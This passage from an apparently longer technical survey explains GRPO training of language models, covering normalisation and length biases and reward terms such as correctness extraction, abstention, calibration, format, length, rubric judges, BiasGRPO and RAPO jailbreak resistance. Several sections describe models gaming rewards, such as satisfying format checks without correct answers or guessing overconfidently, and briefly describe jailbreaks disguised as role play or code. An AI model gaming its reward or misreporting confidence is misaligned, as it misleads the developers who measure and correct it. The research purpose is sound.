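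Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards also means that, with very large groups, GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, where $p$ is the pass rate, instead of the average of $p$. Raising a pass rate from 1% to 2%, or from 98% to 99%, then increases the objective about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. The division raised the share of the update going to very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. They also simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts, each with a single adjustable probability of success. GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The simulation is much simpler than training a language model, but it suggests that a developer who cares most about hard problems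 might want to keep this bias.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) describes another distortion, which dividing by the standard deviation rescales but doesn't remove. At a pass rate of 1%, every group of eight that contributes to the update has at least one correct answer, so its mean score is at least 0.125. A wrong answer in that group therefore scores at least 0.125 below the baseline, but only 0.01 below the policy's true expected score.

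### The evidence from Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which drops both divisions, on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. The training questions came from MATH, and the reward was 1 if the answer contained the correct final result and 0 otherwise. Under both methods, answers got longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the two methods had similar accuracy, but Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter. The researchers saw the same contrast in length with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta that had extra pre-training on mathematics.

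This is good evidence that the update rule can lengthen answers by itself, since the reward was the same in both runs. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length division. It also doesn't show that the update rule caused all of the growth, because answers got longer under Dr. GRPO too.

In the paper's best-known result, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight GPUs raised its average score on the five benchmarks from 38.2% to 51.4%, with a final score of 43.3% on AIME 2024. This shows that the method works, but it isn't evidence about the biases because there was no matching run with GRPO.

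The paper also gives average answer lengths, in characters, for DeepSeek's R1-Zero and the model it started from, on 500 MATH questions.

| | Before reinforcement learning | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

R1-Zero's wrong answers are much longer than its correct ones, but the gap existed before reinforcement learning, and both kinds of answer grew by the same factor. Liu and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation than length bias, which is that hard questions need longer answers and also produce more of the mistakes. These figures don't show how much dividing by length contributed to R1-Zero's long answers.

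### Averaging over all tokens has a bias of its own

One remedy is to give every token in the group the same weight, as *DAPO* does, so that long and short wrong answers get the same penalty per token. But *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this weighting makes the balance between correct and wrong answers depend on their lengths.

Suppose a group has two correct answers of 500 tokens each, with advantage +1, and two wrong answers of 1,000 tokens each, with advantage −1. If the update rule averages the loss over all 3,000 tokens, the wrong answers have twice the influence of the correct ones because they contain twice as many tokens. GRPO's original rule gives the two sides equal influence because it averages within each answer first.

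"Bias" has two meanings here. Liu and colleagues call an update unbiased if, on average, it points in the direction that raises the expected reward. By that standard, long answers should have more influence, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Huang and colleagues use "bias" to mean an imbalance between the two sides, which can make training less stable even when the update is unbiased in the first sense.

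The paper proposes balanced aggregation, which averages over tokens separately for the correct and the wrong answers, then weights each average by the number of answers it covers. Its experiments used two Qwen models, trained on two sets of mathematics problems for 500 steps with 16 answers per prompt. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, averaged over six mathematics and coding benchmarks.

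| Model | Training problems | Average within each answer first | Average over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that averaging over all tokens suits the 7-billion-parameter model and averaging within answers suits the smaller one. They attribute this to answer length. The larger model's answers varied more in length, so giving each answer equal weight did more harm, while the smaller model had a wider gap in length between correct and wrong answers. The explanation is plausible, but at the end of training on DAPO-17k, the larger model did better with averaging within answers. Balanced aggregation finished first in three of the four settings,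 sometimes by only 0.3 points.

They also found that the training loss drifted well above zero when they averaged over all tokens, but stayed near zero with the other two rules. This result adds less information than it seems to, because when the policy hasn't yet moved from the one that generated the answers, the loss is just the negative of the length-weighted average of the advantages. In the group above, it is +0.33 because the wrong answers are longer.

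*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO reduces the two biases but makes updates noisier.

### Taking the loss apart

In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) removed other parts of the GRPO loss. They trained three small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, with eight answers per prompt and a limit of 512 tokens. The reward was 1 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test problems.

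| Training | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 61.1% | 37.9% |
| GRPO | 50.9% | 71.0% | 43.0% |
| GRPO without negative advantages | 35.6% | 70.6% | 41.3% |
| GRPO without clipping or probability ratios | 53.1% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Raw rewards in place of advantages, also without clipping | 44.7% | 63.6% | 41.1% |

Setting negative advantages to zero had the most striking effect on length. Within 20 steps, the smallest model's answers shrank to almost nothing and its reward collapsed. The other two models' answers shortened gradually. The answers shortened because the models trained only on successes, not because any reward term favoured short answers. Carrino and colleagues call the collapse reward hacking, but reward hacking would have produced a high reward.

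That result may depend on the setup. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* tested a variant that reinforces only above-average answers, and the variant's final accuracy was at most about 3 points below the standard run's. Another variant, which divides by a constant instead of the answer's length, also made little difference to accuracy.

The version without clipping beat GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons across nine benchmarks, lost nine and tied one. Chance could easily produce this split, though Carrino and colleagues read it as a possible advantage. The two methods have identical gradients when there is only one update per batch. But in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, making 32 updates from each batch without clipping lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.3 points, and clipping eliminated this drop.

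### The policy that GRPO settles on

A *stationary policy* is one that the update leaves unchanged, so it is where training could come to rest. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* derives it for a simplified GRPO that treats each answer as a single unit and ignores clipping. Every answer that keeps some probability satisfies

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{1 - \bar{A}(y)/\beta}$$

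where $\bar{A}(y)$ is the answer's expected advantage when the rest of its group comes from the same policy.

The usual theory has an exponential in place of this fraction, and the two differ greatly at the extremes. GRPO leaves an answer with an expected advantage of $-9\beta$ at a tenth of its reference probability, while an exponential of the same quantity would leave it at about one part in 8,000, relative to an average answer. The difference comes from GRPO's penalty term. Its value estimates the ordinary KL divergence, but its gradient at a stationary policy matches that of the reverse divergence, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's own. The policy is therefore penalised heavily for giving very low probability to anything the reference model would have produced.

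Group size also changes the result. For a prompt with two possible answers, where the reference model gives the better one 10% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.04, the stationary policy gives the better answer 96.4% of the time with groups of two and 99.9% with very large groups. With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the penalty as the policy concentrates on one answer, because the penalty's effective strength is $\beta$ times the standard deviation.

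When GRPO uses groups of two, each advantage is +1 or −1, so an answer's expected advantage is its probability of beating another of the policy's answers minus its probability of losing. GRPO therefore optimises a win rate in this case. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains directly on pairwise preferences, maximises the same quantity apart from constants.

Optimising a win rate can turn a judge's slight preference into a strong preference in the policy. Suppose a judge gives separate, noisy scores to a long and a short version of the same answer, and the long one scores higher 55% of the time. If the two versions start with equal probabilities and $\beta = 0.04$, the stationary policy gives the long version 84% of the time. The usual formula depends on the size of the score gap, so if the average scores differ by only 0.01, it gives the long version 56% of the time.

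Dividing by the standard deviation can change where training settles even when the reward stays the same. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) tested predictions about stationary policies by training with a diversity bonus, a reward that depends on the other answers in the group. With groups of four, the predicted probability at which training settles was 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division settled at 0.695. With groups of eight, the prediction was 0.713 and the result was 0.717.

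### Blaming a reward term for longer answers

If answers get longer after training, that is only weak evidence that a particular reward term caused it. The standard run in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* rewarded only correctness, and average length still rose from 107 to 136 tokens on one seed and from 106 to 126 on the other, while accuracy more than doubled. Some of the added length may be useful working, and the length division may have contributed. In a run with a judge or a style term, the reward could also contribute.

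Measuring length separately for correct and wrong answers helps to tell these causes apart. Dividing by length should make wrong answers longer and correct ones shorter, whereas a term that favours length should lengthen both. The comparison has to use the same prompts throughout, because as the policy improves, its remaining mistakes come increasingly from hard prompts that need long answers.

A more direct test is to keep the reward fixed and divide by a constant instead of by answer length. If answers grow just as much, dividing by length probably wasn't the cause. The test only makes sense if the training software normally divides by length.

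Even when a reward term causes a bias, the update rule affects how large that bias becomes. Training with the judge that slightly favoured length produced long answers 84% of the time under one rule and 56% under another. A training run without that judge would therefore measure its effect only for the averaging rule, normalisation, group size and KL penalty used in that run.

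## Reward terms computed by rules

A rule-based reward term is a score that a program computes from a rollout, sometimes with the help of stored data such as a known result, without asking a person or another model for a verdict. DeepSeek's R1-Zero set a pattern that many later recipes follow. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, its reward was the sum of two terms with equal weight:

$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

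The accuracy term compares the final answer with the known result or, for code, runs the program on test cases. The format term checks that the model has put its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag, so that people can tell the reasoning from the answer. If each term is either 0 or 1, a wrong answer with the tags gets the same reward as a correct one without them. DeepSeek used no learned reward model here because it had seen reward hacking with such models in large training runs, and because retraining them takes a lot of compute.

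The choice of rules also determined which problems the model was trained on. The supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

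Training recipes from 2025 and 2026 mostly keep the two terms and add others. Some of the added terms reward the model for admitting ignorance or stating its confidence accurately, and others depend on the length of the answer. R1 itself added a term that rewards reasoning in one language.

### Checking correctness

For a question with a known result, the program first has to find the final answer in the text (*extraction*) and then decide whether it equals the known result (*matching*). A small experiment posted on an online forum shows how much can go wrong in extraction. It applied three extractors to 500 responses that a half-billion-parameter Qwen model gave to GSM8K problems. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, identified the final answer in each response. It agreed with hand labels on 48 of 50 responses, and the person labelling seems to have made mistakes on the other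 two. Based on the answers Haiku identified, 140 of the 500 responses were correct.

| What the extractor looks for | Correct answers accepted, of 140 | Wrong answers accepted, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| The known result anywhere in the text | 135 | 57 |
| The last number in the text | 128 | 5 |
| The number inside the requested answer tags | 44 | 2 |

The first rule would accept a list of every number from 10 to 20 when the result is 14. It rewards about one wrong answer in six. The tag rule rejects more than two thirds of the correct answers because the model often omits the tags. The last-number rule does best, though it fails on an ending like "so she saves $40 every 6 weeks".

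Training with a faulty extractor can make a model seem to improve more than it has. When the tag rule was used as the reward, accuracy by that rule rose from 10% to 27%, but accuracy by the last-number rule rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%. The share of answers with the right tags rose from 42% to 89%, so most of the apparent gain came from the model learning to use the tags. A developer who measures progress with the same function that computes the reward can't see this.

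The most accurate extractor, the last-number rule, didn't produce the best model. After training with it, the model got 32% of 50 test questions right when it always chose its most probable token, down from 46% before training. I wouldn't read much into a gap of seven answers from a single seed, especially since accuracy on sampled answers rose in the same run.

Matching answers is also difficult, because a character-by-character comparison rejects "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2". For mathematics, developers can use algebra software such as SymPy, which parses both expressions and compares their values. This doesn't work for names and phrases, so an exact comparison marks "USA" wrong if the stored answer is "United States". Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem but make lucky guesses more common. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. If a quarter of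 the answers in a group are correct by luck, GRPO gives each of them, and the reasoning before it, an advantage of 1.73.

For code, the verifier runs the program. DeepSeek's contest problems came with hidden tests of correctness and speed, and a bug fix had to pass all of the project's unit tests. The tests are the weak point, since any program that passes them earns the reward. DeepSeek had to create its own tests for 7,655 contest problems, gathered for R1's supervised training, whose official tests were not public. It had a language model write programs that generate test inputs. It then used known correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept tests that known wrong submissions failed. The same filter would suit tests used to compute a reward. Running tests is also slow, so DeepSeek's system scores some rollouts while it is still generating others.

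### Partial credit

*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a reward of 1 or 0 for the final result is simple but gives sparse feedback, which makes updates noisy. If four programs all fail at least one test, an all-or-nothing rule gives them all 0 and the policy learns nothing. A reward equal to the fraction of tests passed might instead give 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first program would get an advantage of 1.73.

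The first program may not be closer to a solution. If seven of the ten tests expect the output 0, a program that prints 0 for every input scores 0.7. Shrinking the partial credit tenfold, to 0.07 and 0.03, doesn't help in this group, because GRPO removes the scale of the scores. It does help once another rollout solves the problem. With scores of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, the program that prints 0 gets an advantage of +0.42, but with scores of 1, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.03, it gets −0.51.

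The survey also lists rewards for valid intermediate steps, which a rule can compute only if the steps are in a form that a program can check. Another option, which needs no known correct answer, is to reward answers that agree with the model's other attempts, but this also rewards a mistake that most attempts share.

### How a scoring rule sets a policy on guessing

A correctness rule also determines when the model should admit that it doesn't know. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Under this rule, guessing has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

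More generally, suppose a rule pays $c$ for a correct answer, $a$ for abstaining and $w$ for a wrong answer. Answering with probability $p$ of being right earns $pc + (1-p)w$ on average, which beats $a$ when

$$p > \frac{a - w}{c - w}$$

| Correct | Abstains | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |

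Shifting or rescaling all three rewards by the same amount leaves the threshold unchanged. A rule that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error or an abstention therefore encourages guessing just as much as the rule in the first row.

GRPO follows these thresholds only if its groups are large. In a group of two, only the order of the scores matters, so a penalty of −3 has the same effect as one of −1, and the threshold is 50% in both cases.

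Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested the first two policies on guessing. They used GRPO to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions, once with a binary reward (+1 for correct, −1 otherwise) and once with a three-valued reward (+1 for correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong). The table gives averages over four benchmarks, with and without retrieved documents. Responses that are neither correct nor wrong are abstentions.

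| Model and setting | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | Binary | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | Three-valued | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | Binary | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | Three-valued | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no documents | Binary | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Three-valued | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
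| Qwen2.5 7B, with documents | Binary | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| | Three-valued | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

Before training, the Llama model abstained on about 15% of questions without documents, so the binary reward removed an existing behavior. The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by far more than correct ones. In the first setting, correct answers fell by 5.7 points and wrong ones by 42.8. If the model abstained on roughly the questions it would otherwise have guessed, it would have got about 12% of them right, well below the threshold of 50%. The same calculation gives 15% to 22% in the other settings.

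The model also seems to have learned when to abstain, not just to abstain often. Wei and colleagues compared the three-valued reward with supervised training that taught the model to answer "I don't know" to questions it had failed in all of 256 attempts. Without documents, Llama abstained about as often after the supervised training, on 47% of questions, but answered only 19.9% correctly, against 31.0% with the three-valued reward.

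Under GRPO, a fixed reward of 0 for abstaining can encourage or discourage abstention, because each rollout is scored relative to its group. If three rollouts are wrong and one abstains, the abstention is the best of the group and gets an advantage of +1.73. If three are correct and one abstains, the abstention gets −1.73. Wei and colleagues found that abstention became more common in groups with no correct answer and less common in groups with at least one.

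The main measure, accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, rose from −26.7 with the binary reward to 10.5 with the three-valued one for Llama without documents. The three-valued reward uses the same formula, so the improvement is unsurprising. Someone who can check answers easily might still prefer the model trained with the binary reward, because it gets more questions right.

### Paying for accurate confidence

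The threshold in a three-valued reward is fixed during training, although a doctor and a quiz player may want different ones. The alternative is to have the model state a probability $q$ that its answer is correct and to score that number too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With $z = 1$ for a correct answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

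$$r = z - (q - z)^2$$

A correct answer earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p\big(1 - (1-q)^2\big) - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best to state the true probability. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.01 on average if the model states 10%, but −0.80 if it states 100%.

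The reward needs both of its terms. If only the squared error counted, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would get a perfect score, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.24 on average. Damani and colleagues raise this problem with earlier methods that trained for calibration alone. They also show that some scoring rules cannot replace the squared error. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer at 50% earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.

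The reward gives little incentive to be right on hard questions, because raising $p$ from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under the plain correctness rule. The derivation also assumes that training maximises the expected reward, which GRPO with its usual normalisation does only approximately.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often lack the evidence it needed. Another run used 15,000 mathematics problems. The *calibration error* in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped into ten bands by confidence.

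| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

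The errors under the correctness reward are close to the share of wrong answers in every row, as they would be if the model claimed near-certainty every time. RLCR removes most of this overconfidence on familiar tasks with little loss of accuracy, but the gap of 0.21 or 0.25 on unfamiliar tasks is still large.

A model could score almost perfectly on calibration error on HotpotQA by stating 62% confidence in every answer, so a low calibration error alone doesn't show that its confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. A better check is how often a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. For RLCR this was 69%, where chance is 50%, so its stated confidence carries some information about individual answers.

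The reward improved calibration more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. Damani and colleagues gave that instruction to the model trained on correctness alone, and its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the uncertainty analysis, its error rose to 0.09, still far below the other model's, and its answers were less than half as long.

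### Training on format alone

A format term is usually 1 if the answer has the required tags or box and 0 if it doesn't. It is easy to compute and learn, but it doesn't reward content. In two experiments, models trained on a format term alone had opposite results.

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, rewarded a mathematics model for putting a valid mathematical expression in a box, whether or not it was correct. For about the first 15 steps, accuracy rose as fast as in standard GRPO with a correctness reward, and these steps produced more than 85% of the total improvement. After that, the format-only run stalled. Its final accuracy, averaged over three benchmarks, was 51.6%, compared with 53.0% with the correctness reward and 36.6% before training. In the forum experiment, the model learned the format perfectly but lost nearly all of its accuracy.

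| | Xin and colleagues | Forum experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 0.5 billion parameters |
| Training problems | 7,500 or 17,000 | 100 |
| What earned the reward | A box with valid mathematics in it | The requested answer tags |
| How the test found the answer | Answer-extraction software | Last number in the text |
| Correct format, before and after | 87.3% → 96.3% | 43.8% → 100% |
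| Accuracy, before and after | 61.7% → 70.1% | 22.8% → 2.5% |

The percentages for Xin and colleagues come from a separate comparison on MATH-500, with sampled answers.

Part of the difference probably comes from how the answers were extracted. In the study by Xin and colleagues, format and accuracy rose by similar amounts, 9.0 and 8.4 points. If their software could credit only well-formatted answers, then accuracy among those answers rose only from 71% to 73%, and training mainly made existing solutions readable to the software. With the correctness reward, accuracy among well-formatted answers was 78%. In the forum experiment, the last-number rule ignored the tags, so better formatting couldn't raise measured accuracy and hide any damage to the reasoning.

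The extractor can't explain the whole collapse. Neither reward depended on the content of the answer, so a box containing "1" would earn the full reward on every problem. The larger model already used the right format most of the time, so its well-formatted rollouts were mostly ordinary solutions, and reinforcing them did little harm. The smaller model used the tags less than half the time. If its tagged answers tended to skip the working, training would have reinforced that habit too. The prompt also included the number 42 in tags as an example, and copying it would have earned the full reward.

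By step 20, format had reached 97% and accuracy had fallen to 6%. From then on, the scores within nearly every group were equal, so the reward could not restore accuracy. The same lack of signal probably explains why the larger model stopped improving.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. Scoring both models with both extractors would at least separate the effect of measurement from that of training. Results from Xin and colleagues' other models suggest that the starting model matters. A Llama-based model reached 30.4% with format-only training and 38.7% with the correctness reward, a much wider gap than for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

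An easy remedy in the forum experiment was to reward both correctness and format, with more weight on correctness. Format compliance then rose from 39% to 84%, and accuracy rose from 25.8% to 32.5%.

### Length

A length term depends on an answer's token count. The simplest version increases the reward in proportion to length, in the hope that longer reasoning is better. Xin and colleagues tried adding an answer's length, as a fraction of the limit, to its correctness score. A wrong answer that filled the limit therefore scored 1, almost as much as a correct answer that used a tenth of it. By step 54, 52.9% of answers were being cut off at the limit, often before they reached a result.

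Their own term rises to a peak and then falls. With $x$ for the length as a fraction of the limit and $m$ for the position of the peak, it is

$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{m}\right)^2 & \text{if } x \le m \\[2ex] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x-m}{1-m}\right)^2 & \text{if } x > m \end{cases}$$

They set the limit at 3,072 tokens and $m$ at 0.5. An answer of 768 tokens earns 0.75, one of 1,536 tokens earns 1, and one that reaches the limit earns −1. They add this term to the format reward, and an answer in the wrong format can't earn more than 0 in total.

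The 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.8% when trained with the format-and-length reward, which does not check answers, and 53.0% with the correctness reward. More than half of that difference comes from two extra problems solved on AIME 2024, which has only 30. Four other runs with smooth curves of this kind scored between 55.0% and 57.4%, but a version with straight lines and the same peak scored only 51.0%. Of six models tested, three scored higher with the format-and-length reward and three with the correctness reward.

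Xin and colleagues conclude that training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. They report that the untrained model solved 94.0% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 64 attempts, and that the trained versions did hardly any better. They expect the method to help little when the model is weak at the task, which fits the collapse in the forum experiment.

### Language consistency

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, having learned from a good deal of text in both. For R1, DeepSeek added a term equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language:

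$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

DeepSeek scored reasoning by the fraction of its words in the target language, so 180 words out of 200 earned 0.9. It added this score directly to the rest of the reward, even though doing so slightly reduced performance.

The rule can penalise harmless mixing, such as a foreign name or a technical term with no common translation. GRPO can magnify even a small penalty when the answers otherwise score the same. The rule also does not measure whether the reasoning is clear, since a page that repeats one English sentence scores 1.

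## Reward terms scored by another model

A program can check that a letter of condolence is in English, but not that it is tactful. It also can't check whether a response is helpful or has a certain personality, such as the "Nerdy" one that OpenAI rewarded. Developers use another model to grade such qualities. Some give a general-purpose language model written instructions for judging the output. Others train a smaller model to produce a score, using texts that people or other models have rated or compared.

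### From a rubric to a number

A rubric splits a vague quality into criteria that a judge can mark separately. For the letter of condolence, a developer might choose these four:

1. It acknowledges the death directly (3 points).
2. It doesn't tell the reader how to grieve (3 points).
3. It recalls something particular about the person who died (1 point).
4. It offers a specific kind of help (1 point).

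The judge gets the prompt and one letter, and marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_{ij}$ is the judge's verdict on letter $i$. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CriPO*, work through a group of four answers with these weights and the following verdicts.

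| Letter | Criteria met | Points, of 8 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.61 |
| B | 1 and 3 | 4 | 0.50 | −0.23 |
| C | 2 and 3 | 4 | 0.50 | −0.23 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 0.375 | −1.15 |

No letter offers specific help, so the policy can't learn to offer it from this group. Xia and colleagues call such a criterion *unexplored*. Letters B and C recall something about the dead person, but both become less likely because each misses a 3-point criterion. The third criterion is therefore *suppressed*. When the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, more than a quarter of the samples had a suppressed criterion at any stage of training.

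Suppression is less of a problem over many groups than it appears in a single one. If recalling a memory were unrelated to the other criteria, letters that recalled one would score slightly higher on average, and training would slowly favour them. The problem lasts only if those letters tend to fail a heavier criterion, in which case the update is consistent with the weights. An unexplored criterion is more serious, because more groups like this one wouldn't help.

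CriPO addresses both problems by running the policy again with extra instructions. For an unexplored criterion, it shows the policy the group's best answer and prompts it to revise that answer to meet the criterion. Training then moves the policy's ordinary token probabilities towards those it produces with the extra instructions. For a suppressed criterion, CriPO prompts the policy to remove whatever meets the criterion, and treats tokens whose probability falls below 10% as the passage that meets it. It then replaces the negative advantages of those tokens with zero or a small positive number.

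On five medicine and science benchmarks, CriPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average score by 3.3 points over plain GRPO, with about 7% more training time. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lost signals because CriPO, unlike plain GRPO, also gives the policy the text of the missing criteria.

### BiasGRPO: who decides what is biased

*BiasGRPO* rewards text that contains less social bias (stereotypes and prejudices about groups of people). It arranged 2,930 sentences from three public datasets on stereotypes into 9,000 sets of four. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet took turns picking the most and least biased sentence in each set. A statistical method converted these choices into a score for each sentence, from 0 for the most biased to 1 for the least, and a small model with 0.1 billion parameters learned to predict the scores. A sentence about a chess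 player's strategic play scored 0.96, one calling a parking attendant an inattentive parent scored 0.61, and one calling Arabs violent scored 0.

Judgments from three commercial language models therefore determined what counted as biased. Preferences enter the training through the scorer, since choosing the best and worst of four sentences shows which sentence is preferred in five of the six pairs.

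The researchers checked the scorer on 1,000 texts against the Perspective API, an automatic tool that rates attacks on people's identity. The rank correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.38 for the next best scorer, which was trained on human annotations. These correlations measure agreement with another program rather than with people.

They then trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, with groups of four and bias scores as the only reward. In the table, toxicity is the average score for the model's continuations of given texts, and lower is better. BBQ is a set of questions about people from different social groups, and the test used only those whose correct answer is that the text doesn't say. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

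| Test | Before training | DPO | PPO | GRPO | GRPO with the human-annotated scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, BOLD | 0.0293 | 0.0222 | 0.0268 | 0.0140 | 0.0219 |
| Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.0282 | 0.0234 | 0.0262 | 0.0198 | 0.0223 |
| BBQ, correct | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 31.0% |
| TruthfulQA, correct | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% | 40.6% |

Both the algorithm and the scorer affected the results. GRPO clearly beat PPO on toxicity with the same scorer, but replacing that scorer with the human-annotated one removed almost all of GRPO's lead over DPO on BOLD and most of it on RealToxicityPrompts. The BBQ result is weaker than it looks because 31.2% is about what random guessing would give on three-option questions, and because some of the scorer's training sentences came from BBQ. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model,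 toxicity fell again, but the BBQ score dropped from 48.7% to 47.2%.

One prompt asked each model to fill a blank with "he/she" in a sentence about an activist. The models trained with DPO and PPO wrote "he/she", while the one trained with GRPO wrote "the activist". The paper counts this as desirable because the instruction assumed only two genders. A user who wanted a pronoun would call it a failure to follow instructions. The scorer was trained on isolated sentences, and no other reward term measured whether an answer followed the prompt. The paper argues that the steady TruthfulQA score rules out a general loss of comprehension, but a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how well a model follows instructions in free text.

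### RAPO: what a risk-awareness score pays for

In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train reasoning models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role play or a coding task. They had found that a model's reasoning contained a larger share of safety-related text when it refused such prompts than when it complied. On the most complex prompts they tested, the share was 24.8% when the model refused and 6.4% when it complied.

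Their recipe starts with supervised training that teaches the model to open its reasoning with a paragraph about the risks of the request. GRPO then maximises

$$r = R_{\text{risk}} + G_{\text{general}}$$

where $R_{\text{risk}}$ is −1, 0 or 1 and depends on the opening paragraph, and $G_{\text{general}}$ is −1 or 1 and depends on the final response. If the prompt comes from a harmful dataset, the general judge rewards a refusal. If it comes from a benign one, the judge rewards a helpful response.

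The paper describes the risk score as a check that the safety reasoning is adequate for the complexity of the prompt. The judge's instructions define adequacy and complexity largely by counting sentences.

| Prompt | Level | Length of safety paragraph that earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence, or a direct request | 1 | 2 to 4 sentences |
| Two or three sentences, or role play and indirect language | 2 | 5 to 8 sentences |
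| More than four sentences, or code, ciphers and multi-step tasks | 3 or higher | More than 8 sentences |

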